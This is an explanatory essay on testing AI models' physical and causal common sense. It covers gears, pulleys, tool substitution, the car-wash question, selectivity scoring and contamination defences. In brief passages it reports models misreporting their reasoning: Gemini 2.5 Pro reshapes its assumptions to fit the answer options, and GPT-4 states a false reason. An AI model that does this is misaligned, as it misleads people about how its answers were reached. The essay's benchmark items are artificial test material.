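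| Causation | Tom pushes his barometer's needle from "rain" to "fair" with a finger. Should he now expect better weather? | Yes | People write that a rising barometer means fair weather | The needle moves by itself |
| Unusual uses of objects | You have to draw a circle without a compass. Do you use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove? | The ruler | Rulers and compasses appear together in lists of school supplies | "circle" becomes "straight line" |
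| Unstated requirements | Nina's toolbox is locked, and its only key is inside it. Should she open it with the key or a crowbar? | The key | Keys open locks | "inside it" becomes "under it" |

### Nine eggs and a laptop

In the best-known question about support, from 2023, Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to make a stable stack from a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Few people have written about stacking these objects, so there was little text to draw an answer from. An earlier model suggested balancing the eggs on the nail and putting the laptop on top, according to a press report quoted in the online discussion *Over half of all tech industry workers view AI as overrated*. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on them.

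The answer was good, but one success is weak evidence. *Physical Reasoning*, a page in a public guide to writing prompts, now prints the question word for word, so a recent model may answer correctly from memory. A tester could check for this by changing nine eggs to one. A laptop would fall off a single egg, so a system that repeats the famous answer will get this version wrong.

Questions about packing and stacking can also have easy shortcuts. *NEWTON* (2023) asks which of an amplifier, a crescent roll, a crouton and a flower arrangement should go at the bottom of a box. A system that picks the heaviest item gets it right without thinking about the box. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (2025) has a harder case with a pen, a mug, a keyboard and a basket full of stationery. The basket has to go above the mug and the keyboard because its contents stick out at the top, even though it looks like a good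 base. It could go at the bottom if somebody emptied it and turned it upside down.

*ESI-Bench* (2026) gets its answers from a physics simulation instead of a person's judgment. A program stacks two or three solid objects in every possible order and lets each stack settle. A layer counts as upright if it tilts by less than about 26 degrees. The program also scales the objects to the same width and depth, so a system can't rely on always putting the widest one at the bottom.

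Current models can also stack real objects. In *SEAR* (2026), models practiced with a robot for several hours. Claude Fable stacked blocks to a record 310 mm, while GPT-6 Astra reached 156 mm. Block stacking tests gripping and placing more than the egg question does, since cubes can go in any order.

### Gears in a row

Gears are especially useful because a program can write the questions and compute the answers. Where two gears mesh, their teeth move in the same direction, say downward. If the right edge of one gear moves down, that gear is turning clockwise. The left edge of its neighbor is also moving down, so the neighbor is turning counterclockwise. Write $d_k = 1$ if gear $k$ turns clockwise and $d_k = -1$ if it turns counterclockwise. Then

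$$d_{k+1} = -d_k, \quad \text{so} \quad d_k = (-1)^{k-1} d_1$$

Gear $k$ therefore turns the same way as gear 1 only if $k$ is odd. If the row bends into a closed ring of $n$ gears, the last gear also meshes with the first, which adds the condition

$$d_1 = -d_n = (-1)^n d_1$$

A ring of $n$ meshed gears locks if $n$ is odd. Three gears that all mesh with each other cannot turn, but four in a ring can.

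A program can vary the length of the row, which gear somebody turns, the direction they turn it, and which gear the question is about. Rows of 3 to 12 gears give 1,140 different questions. Testers can add as many more as they want by using longer rows, rings and other objects (cogs in a clock, rollers pressed together), and the program can always compute the right answer. They can also generate new questions after a model has finished training, so the questions cannot have been in its training data.

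Models still make mistakes on short rows of gears. *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026) gives an example from a model trained under another model's supervision. The rightmost of three gears turns counterclockwise, and the model correctly concludes that the middle one turns clockwise. Its explanation reads smoothly, but it misses the second reversal and concludes that the last gear turns clockwise "as well".

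A system that gets every row right may only have learned that odd-numbered gears match the first one, which it could do without representing teeth, contact or turning. A person who notices the rule will probably stop picturing gears too, and nobody would say that she doesn't understand them. Unlike a system that has learned only the rule, she can tell when it no longer applies, so the tester should ask about those cases.

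Belts are one way to do this. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) gives the rules: a belt makes two wheels turn the same way, and a crossed belt makes them turn opposite ways. If $r$ is the number of meshes and crossed belts between gear 1 and gear $k$, then

$$d_k = (-1)^r d_1$$

If six wheels stand in a row, each joined to the next by one of three kinds of link, there are $3^5 = 243$ arrangements. A system that still counts wheels predicts that the last wheel always turns opposite to the first, which is correct in 122 arrangements, almost exactly as many as it would get right by guessing.

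The system could learn to count reversals instead, so the tester also needs cases that counting can't answer. If somebody removes gear 4 from a row of six, gears 5 and 6 stop turning. If a pebble jams gear 6, gear 1 cannot turn either, because solid teeth can't pass through each other. If the pebble lies beside gear 6, nothing changes. A system that also gets these right has connected its rule to some facts about solid objects.

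Questions about size and speed offer another check. One problem in *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems* (2026) has a central gear driving two smaller gears, one of which is fixed to a large gear. Both models in the study got it wrong. The large gear has to turn exactly as fast as the small one attached to it, so the rule of thumb that big gears turn slowly doesn't apply.

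The answer options should cover every possible outcome. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) reports a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro used the sizes in the picture to work out how a gear would turn, then found that its result was not an option. It then assumed that two of the gears were the same size, because this led to an answer on the list. For a row of gears, "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "it doesn't turn" cover every outcome.

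### Pulleys and what models counted

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested models on pulleys in three studies, each addressing a weakness in the one before. They asked about mechanical advantage, which is how much a pulley system reduces the force needed to lift a load. With a mechanical advantage of 2, you pull half as hard but have to pull twice as much rope. The models received only the code for drawing a picture, not the picture itself.

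The first study used 810 diagrams with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. More pulleys usually mean a larger advantage, so Robertson and Wolff added some pulleys that redirect the rope without reducing the force. GPT-4o was right 26.1% of the time and the three other models 23% to 24%, compared with about 20% for guessing. The models' estimates followed the number of pulleys more closely than anything else. The models ignored irrelevant details such as ceiling height, so they had picked out a relevant feature but relied on it too much.

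In the second study, Robertson and Wolff paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts and asked which had the greater mechanical advantage. Counting pulleys could no longer help, but the models still averaged 80.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 sometimes gave a false reason for a right answer, in one case saying that the working system had more pulleys when both had three.

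The models might have told the diagrams apart only by how messy they looked. The third study therefore used broken systems that looked tidy and connected, but in which pulling the rope put no force on the weight. Average accuracy fell to 50.8%. GPT-4o scored 55.3%, slightly better than chance, but it did not tend to get the same pairs right when the researchers swapped left and right. They concluded that its small advantage was probably luck.

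All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't describe current ones. Drawing code is also an unusual way to present a pulley, and Robertson and Wolff did not test people on it, but the models' success with jumbled diagrams shows that they could read the code at least roughly. The sequence of studies is still worth copying, because a tester who stopped after the second would have given the models too much credit.

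### Pushing the barometer's needle

A barometer's needle and the weather go together because both depend on air pressure. If Tom sees the needle rise, he has evidence that the pressure has risen. If he pushes it up himself, he has learned nothing about the pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do$ for an action that sets something from outside, which makes the difference easy to state:

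$$P(\text{fair} \mid \text{needle up}) > P(\text{fair})$$

$$P(\text{fair} \mid do(\text{needle up})) = P(\text{fair})$$

Reporting bias favors the first relation, since people have little reason to write that moving the needle leaves the weather alone.

Another kind of causal question is about what would have happened otherwise. Maya parks a cart on a slope, pulls the handbrake and puts a brick behind the wheel. Would the cart have rolled away without the brick? No, because the brake would have held it, though "yes" sounds right because people put bricks behind wheels to stop them. If the handbrake is broken, the answer becomes yes. *METER* (2026), which has 4,145 passages, combines questions about what causes what, what an action would change, and what would have happened otherwise, all based on the same passage. Because the facts stay the same, a tester can see which kind of question a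 model gets wrong.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of questions about the same events with opposite answers. For example, the monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams. Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, got 52.9% of yes-or-no questions about shared causes right, which is close to guessing. It got 61.2% and 62.9% on the two other kinds of causal structure.

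Wang and colleagues then trained the model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. Training on answers alone left its score on shared causes at 52.4%, but training on written reasoning as well raised it to about 90%. This gain doesn't necessarily show better causal understanding, because the reasoning for one question stated how the events were connected, which is most of what a model needs to know to answer the other. The score before training is better evidence of what the model could work out on its own.

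Removing familiar words is another way to keep a system from answering from memory. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on situations where two independent causes can produce the same effect. If a lawn is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water. The students made this adjustment only weakly, and most models made it more strongly.

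Some versions replaced the names of the causes and effects with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and interrupted the instructions with irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way in every version. Smaller and older models were less consistent, though reasoning step by step helped many of them. The questions had no exactly right answers because they left out how strong each cause was. People also seemed to allow for unmentioned causes, which is sensible because a wet lawn, for example, could be the result of a burst pipe.

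Nonsense names are good for testing whether a system can use a causal rule, but the question has to state the rule. Questions about physical common sense usually leave such rules out. If random strings replaced "wine glass" and "stone floor", nobody could say what happens when one falls on the other.

An invented machine is a useful compromise. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes a "blicket detector", which lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes one block is enough and sometimes it takes two together. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models at the time received written descriptions of the children's trials and had trouble drawing the same conclusions. The method still works for new systems because a tester can invent another machine with different rules.

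More recent models can still leave gaps in long causal explanations. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions about how the world would differ if something changed. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6, scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. Half of the score depended on whether an answer clearly stated the links between its causes and effects, and the other half on whether it covered what the question required. An answer could therefore lose points for a missing step even if its conclusion was true.

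### A teapot for a compass

The teapot question comes from Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They gave children, adults and models the same sets of objects with two tasks. In one, they had to choose the object that goes best with the usual tool, such as the ruler with the compass. In the other, they had to choose the object that could do the tool's job, such as the teapot, whose round bottom can guide a pencil. With three options, guessing is right 33% of the time.

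| | Goes with the tool | Could do its job |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The most informative score is the 8.9% that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, received, because it is far below chance. Yiu and colleagues report that models tended to choose the ruler again. They took the results as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for finding new uses for tools. However, the gap between GPT-4 and the children was already smaller than the gap between the children and the adults.

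In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new questions about replacing a missing tool, each with four options. If you need to hammer a nail without a hammer, the options are a saucepan, which would work, a screwdriver and a saw, which are merely associated with hammers, and an irrelevant object. People got 88.2% right, GPT-4o 81.3% and GPT-3.5 46.7%. When GPT-4o evaluated each option separately before answering, it got 86.0%, which was not significantly different from people's score.

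These questions also have a shortcut, because the right object is never associated with the missing tool. A system that rules out the associated objects and guesses between the remaining two gets 50%. Gjerde and colleagues ran another version with nine options, four associated with the tool and four irrelevant. The shortcut would give only 20% on this version, but GPT-4o got 71.0%, compared with 79.1% for people. This result is much better evidence that its answers depended on what the objects could do.

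The written answers show how GPT-4o improved on GPT-3.5. Asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap because it is made to keep water out. GPT-4o pointed out that an upside-down cap holds water in. But both models did very badly when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They usually chose a peeler, while 80% of people chose the ruler, which is thin and hard enough to cut a soft vegetable. Replacing the cucumber with a raw carrot would make the ruler a poor choice, which would test whether a system considers both materials or has only learned that rulers can cut.

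GPT-4o was released in 2024, and stronger models have replaced it. The nine-option version is now more useful for comparing smaller systems. GPT-3.5 scored 35.3% on it, far below people but well above the 11% expected from guessing.

### The key inside the box

Nina can't use the key in her locked toolbox because she would have to open the box to get it. The question leaves out the fact that she needs the key in her hand, as do almost all stories in which somebody unlocks a door. The car-wash question is similar because its answer depends on the car having to be at the car wash.

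The writer of such a question can start with an ordinary action and list what has to be true before anyone can do it, such as that the tool is within reach and works. The writer then makes one of these conditions false without drawing attention to it. The problem with Nina's key also arises when scissors are sealed in a plastic pack that only scissors can open, or when the ladder somebody needs to climb onto a roof is already up there. Moving the ladder to the garden reverses the answer. A system that has only read about keys in locked boxes will probably get the ladder question wrong.

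The options can give away the answer to this kind of question. Few people would mention a crowbar unless the key were useless, so a system might choose the crowbar for that reason alone. If a system can write, a tester should instead ask it the open question "How can Nina open the toolbox?" For an early system that can't yet write answers, a tester can compare the probability it assigns to "with the key" when the key is inside the box and when the key is under the box.

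## Whether a right answer reflects the facts or a default

The best-known question with an unstated requirement is about washing a car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces it to a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. The writer said he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

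Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the same question and had them choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 wrongly chose "walk". He then asked each model ten times. Five were right every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same two options online, 71.5% correctly chose "drive".

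Some of the stated reasons were odd. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response included the point that the car might have to go through the wash, but it still answered "walk". Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on its first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 meters. On ten further tries, it gave nearly the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

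### Two ways to arrive at "drive"

Sonar's first answer was right by accident, but nobody could have known this from the word "drive" alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may say "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because the model has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To tell these apart, a tester can ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answered for the first reason will now say "walk", while one that answered for the second will still say "drive".

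Wunderlich didn't ask about an errand like the gift card, so even his five perfect scores are ambiguous. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. The small model may have taken into account a fact that the larger one missed, or it may just have tended to answer "drive".

Larger collections of such questions can have the same weakness. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 brainteasers of 20 kinds, ten times each. In one, someone needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 meters along the shore and can walk or sail there. Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason got the best score, 80.3%, but it was right all ten times on only 74% of the questions. Questions like the one about the boat were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%, though there are only five of them. The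 convenient answer is wrong in all five, so a model that always rejected it would get full marks on them.

### Scoring both versions

Li and colleagues write each question as a minimal pair. In the Active version, an unstated constraint applies, such as that the car has to be there. In the Removed version, they change one fact so that it no longer applies. Call the answer that is right in the Active version the cautious answer. Let $p_A$ be how often the system gives the cautious answer in the Active version, and $p_R$ how often it gives it in the Removed version, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

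$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the system's accuracy on the two versions:

$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

A one-sided test like BrainBench's boat questions reports only $p_A$. Subtracting the balanced accuracy shows how much this flatters the system:

$$p_A - \frac{1 + S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

Over-application, $p_R$, is how often the system acts on a constraint that doesn't hold, and $1 - p_A$ is how often it misses one that does. One-sided scores are too high whenever over-application is the more common mistake.

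In the question about Ann and her sledge, the rope version is Active, the pole version is Removed, and "no" is the cautious answer.

| System | $p_A$ (rope) | $p_R$ (pole) | $S$ | Balanced accuracy | Rope-only score is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50 points |
| Always says "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | −50 points |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
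| Says "no" for the rope, "yes" for the pole | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

If a tester asked only about the rope, a system that always says "no" would get full marks and one that always says "yes" would get none, although neither system's answer depends on what Ann is holding. Both systems get the same selectivity score, but that score doesn't show why an answer changed. A system that has only learned to associate "push" with "pole" also gets $S = 1$, so the tester still needs to ask about the frozen rope.

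### Driving 500 meters for coffee

Li and colleagues first looked at seven models with downloadable weights, the smallest with 4 billion parameters and the largest with about 120 billion. They compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word, without letting the models reason first, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is right if the shop is near. The score at distance $d$ is

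$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favors walking. For a model that treats the car's presence as a requirement, the score for the car wash should be negative at every distance. For these models, the score instead fell with distance in much the same way on both errands:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model, and the correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80. Wanting to wash the car made driving more likely, but only as some extra distance would have. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 meters away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

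The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly gave "drive" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question. But even for coffee 10 meters away, it gave "walk" only about two and a half times the probability of "drive", and by 500 meters it favored "drive". The other models favored "walk" until the coffee shop was at least a kilometer away. A modest shift toward "drive" was therefore enough for GPT-OSS-120B to favor the right answer. When Wunderlich had the same model write a reason and an answer, it was right once in ten tries.

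A constraint that only shifts the score can still be enough to produce correct answers. In another set of questions, a person has to get a large purchase home, and four of the six models tested chose correctly at every distance from 50 meters to 50 kilometers. Their curves for the large purchase also had the same shape as a control, but the shift was large enough that distance never outweighed it.

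These curves are useful for testing early systems because they show learning that has not yet changed any answers. At 10 meters, all seven models leaned more toward driving when the errand was washing the car than when it was coffee. EWoK's rule, which compares the probability of the same words in two contexts, counts a shift like this, but selectivity doesn't until the system's choice changes. A snapshot from early in training could have $S = 0$ and a shift already in the right direction. That is neither full success nor complete failure, so the tester should report both numbers.

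### Five kinds of hidden constraint

To see whether the problem goes beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and ran it on 14 models. The misleading detail may be a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a name that sounds right. There are five kinds of hidden constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy when it applies |
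|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same misleading detail, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest version to 84% with the weakest.

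Eleven of the models did worse when the constraint was absent, which suggests that some had been giving the cautious answer by default. But HOB's paired prompts differ by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked were close enough to count as minimal pairs. Changing the errand from washing a car to collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday, for example, also introduces a friend and a birthday. Any of these differences could cause a drop in accuracy.

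### One hundred checked pairs

Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which the two versions differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and none of them saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. HOB's own car-wash scenario appears to have been rejected. The reason could be anything from awkward wording to disagreement about the answer, but Wunderlich's poll shows that people do disagree about the answer.

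Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labeled options. The last column gives their accuracy on the 16 Active questions about presence.

| | Active: cautious answer ($p_A$) | Removed: cautious answer ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) | Presence only ($p_A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 | 85% |
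| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 | – |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so scores on the Active versions alone overstated every model's performance by 4 to 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Active versions with a perfect score, but only fourth on selectivity. In 81 of the pairs it usually answered both versions correctly, and in the other 19 it usually gave the cautious answer to both. GPT-5.4 got 92% of the Active answers right but fell to ninth place because it gave the cautious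 answer to 31% of the Removed questions.

The human score is a little inflated because it comes from the same ratings the researchers used to choose the pairs, and they had thrown out scenarios on which people disagreed. People whose ratings weren't used to choose the pairs would probably score lower. If so, other models besides DeepSeek V4 Pro might match them.

The scores for individual models are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. GPT-5.4's selectivity of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.70. With ten pairs instead of 100, the interval would be roughly three times as wide, and a tester could hardly tell GPT-5.4 from most of the other models.

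Selectivity also counts both mistakes equally, although their consequences differ. Driving 50 meters to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to get the car washed leaves the car dirty. A company choosing an assistant might reasonably prefer the one that is too cautious. But the two mistakes are equally informative to a tester who wants to know whether a system's answer depends on the facts.

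The models over-applied all five kinds of constraint about equally often, but most of the constraints they missed were about presence. They answered 73% of questions about presence correctly, compared with at least 92% for each of the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also tried stating the requirement, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. As a control, they added an irrelevant remark of the same length about the couch's gray cover. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant remark did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. So these models could often use the fact when the question stated it, even though they had not supplied it without that help.

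### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Better instructions might help if models have the facts but don't use them. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 tries for each set of instructions. With no instructions, the model never answered "drive". Telling it that Sarah was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway raised its score to 30%. Having it describe the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the score to 85%, and using all the additions together raised it to 100%.

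Stating the task seems to have been the important step. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers (85% of the total), but described a task for the person in the three wrong ones.

The improvement mostly disappeared inside a real product's instructions. Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short instructions, the model was right 100 times out of 100. With the same four steps inside the 60-line instructions of an interview-coaching product, it was right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it has reasoned. In one case it began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the steps, concluded that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending the drive.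 The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing only those lines.

Neither experiment included an errand for which walking was right. Instructions that simply made Claude favor driving would have produced the same scores, although its written reasons make this less likely. Li and colleagues checked for such side effects by telling four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instructions clearly improved selectivity, which rose by 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps.

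The instruction to list the conditions raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04 because the model gave more cautious answers where no constraint applied. Llama 4 Scout's total on HOB also rose, but the whole gain came from questions without a hidden constraint, and its score on questions with one fell from 67% to 57%.

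The most harmful instruction told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 did about as well as before on the Active questions, but its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to 0.53. A test with only Active questions would have shown almost no change.

These results don't show that instructions never help. Three of the four models already scored above 90% on the Active questions, so they had little room to improve. The four also did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved so much in Jo's experiment.

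### Errors by automated graders

CORE-100's two labeled options let a program read each choice directly. Grading free answers is harder. Jo's first scoring program, for example, looked for the words "walk" and "drive". Nearly every sensible answer discusses both, so the program marked them all as ambiguous and gave every set of instructions a score of 0%.

A language model is a more flexible grader, but what it reads about the question may bias its grades. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. Given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. They then added a note on what the scenario was about, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", using the same note for both versions. GPT-5.4 still graded every answer correctly when the constraint applied. But it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to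 Removed questions, where the constraint did not apply.

With that grader, a perfectly selective model would almost always seem to over-apply constraints. Testers can prevent this by reading the choice directly or by giving the grader separate notes for each version.

Grading may also explain why two papers by some of the same researchers disagree. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports that instructions like those above widened the gap between accuracy on Active and Removed questions by more than 40 percentage points on average. It also reports that when four models reasoned before answering, none got more than 22% of the Removed questions right. One of the four, DeepSeek R1, reasons by default and got 88% of CORE-100's Removed questions right. The questions may have differed as well, but CORE-100's figures are safer to rely on because they come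 from choices that a program could read.

Another experiment in the same paper compares the probabilities of the two answers instead of using graders. The researchers recorded a model's internal state as it read a question that stated the constraint, then copied part of that state into the model as it read the Active version. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly toward the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Yet in both models, a simple classifier distinguished Active from Removed questions using the internal state, with 94.5% and 88% accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B may therefore register the constraint without using it, or the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two versions.

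### Newer models and a famous question

Wu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. Requests with a missing prerequisite were the hardest kind overall. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 30.3% of them and GPT-5.5 on 52.8%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the requests and selected versions that a strong model failed.

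The researchers also found that adding a one-line instruction, such as to check first whether the task is feasible, substantially raised the scores of the two models they tried it on. But all 1,145 requests are impossible, so a model that objected to every request would do very well. These gains therefore need the same check as Jo's. Replacing the slotted spoon with a ladle would show whether the model still objects when the plan is fine.

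The original car-wash question has become much less useful. When Opper, the company behind Wunderlich's test, later put it to six models, all six chose driving, the right answer. But one of them, GPT-5.4, answered only 47% of CORE-100's Active questions about presence correctly. Another, Sonar Pro, included a remark in its explanation that most AI models fail "this 'car wash test'".

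## Whether a right answer was remembered

Sonar Pro mentioned "this 'car wash test'", so it had almost certainly come across the test before, either in its training text or in a web search. A right answer to a question that a system has seen before shows little, but not everything a system remembers is a problem. Suppose a system is asked what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." It may remember this sentence and its answer. It may remember the type, having learned from many similar sentences that "too big" goes with the first noun and "too small" with the second. Or it may remember that a thing has to be smaller than the space it goes into. Only the first two kinds of memory spoil the test, because physical common sense consists largely of facts like the third, which people remember too.

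*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured how exact copies of test questions in the training text affect a model's score. The researchers trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and trained matching models on the same text with test questions inserted, including some from PIQA and WinoGrande. Some questions appeared once and others up to 256 times. A single copy could be enough to raise accuracy on PIQA. But the models did no better on WinoGrande questions they hadn't seen, and the gains did not carry over when the question format changed.

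Training on some questions can also improve a model's answers to similar ones it hasn't seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) worked with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. They trained it further on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions and by about as much on the unseen half. It did no better on a different set of mysteries, though its accuracy there had been close to chance before the extra training. That training included reasoning written out by a stronger model, which may be why the gains spread to unseen questions here and not in Hubble.

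### Six defences, applied to the trophy

| Defence | What the trophy question becomes | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New private question | The cello won't go in the car because it's too long. What is too long? | Memory of the question | Memory of the type |
| Template with changed objects | The lamp doesn't fit in the drawer because it's too big. What is too big? | Memory of the question | Memory of the type, since the pattern stays the same |
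| Invented words | The dax doesn't fit in the wug because it's too big. What is too big? | Memory of the question, and associations between its objects | Memory of the type |
| Paraphrase | The suitcase can't hold the trophy. Which of them is too big? | Memory of the exact words | Memory that the answer is "the trophy" |
| Altered famous question | The trophy fits easily in the suitcase because it's so big. What is so big? | Memory of the question and of the type, which both give the wrong answer | A system that has learned to expect the twist |
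| Changed physical rule | Rain halves the size of everything it touches. The trophy, slightly too big for the suitcase, stands in the rain overnight. Does it fit now? | Memory of the question and of what usually happens | Whether the system knows what real rain does |

A private question stops being private once the tester sends it to a company's model, and until then nobody else can check it for mistakes. Templates avoid this problem because a program can fill them in anew for every test, as VIGNET does with its stories. Invented words such as "dax" give more protection against remembered answers because no text connects them with anything, but the question then has to state every relevant fact about the object.

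### Reworded sentences

Paraphrase seems the easiest defence to interpret, because the same facts should lead to the same answer. The answers to WinoGrande's test questions are private, so researchers often report scores on its public validation set of 1,267 questions. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded these questions in *WinoWhat* to put the blank at the end. Reworded this way, the trophy sentence might become "The suitcase couldn't hold the trophy because of the excessive size of the ___".

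Every model did worse on the reworded questions. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 70%. OPT, with 1.3 billion, fell from 60% to 53%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Remembering the original questions can't explain most of the drop in either of the two model families that Gevers and colleagues checked, both of which have public training data. The Pile, the text that Pythia learned from, contained none of the questions, yet the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%. RedPajama, the text they searched for Llama 1, contained 22 of them, mostly in academic papers. The Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest. Such a small sample could easily hide an effect, but the 22 questions are only 1.7% of the set, so remembering all of them could account for at most 1.7 of the 10 to 12 points that the Llama 1 models lost.

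A model can therefore do worse on reworded questions without having memorized the originals. One reason may be that the scoring changed along with the wording. For the originals, Gevers and colleagues filled in each option and added up the log probabilities of the words after the blank. The reworded questions end with the blank, so they scored the option itself, which could favor common words over rare ones. Some of the new sentences were also stilted, and there are no human scores to show how much harder they were. The researchers plan another version with new wording and the old scoring, which would separate the two changes. Their search looked only for whole questions, so Pythia may have been trained on paraphrases of some of them.

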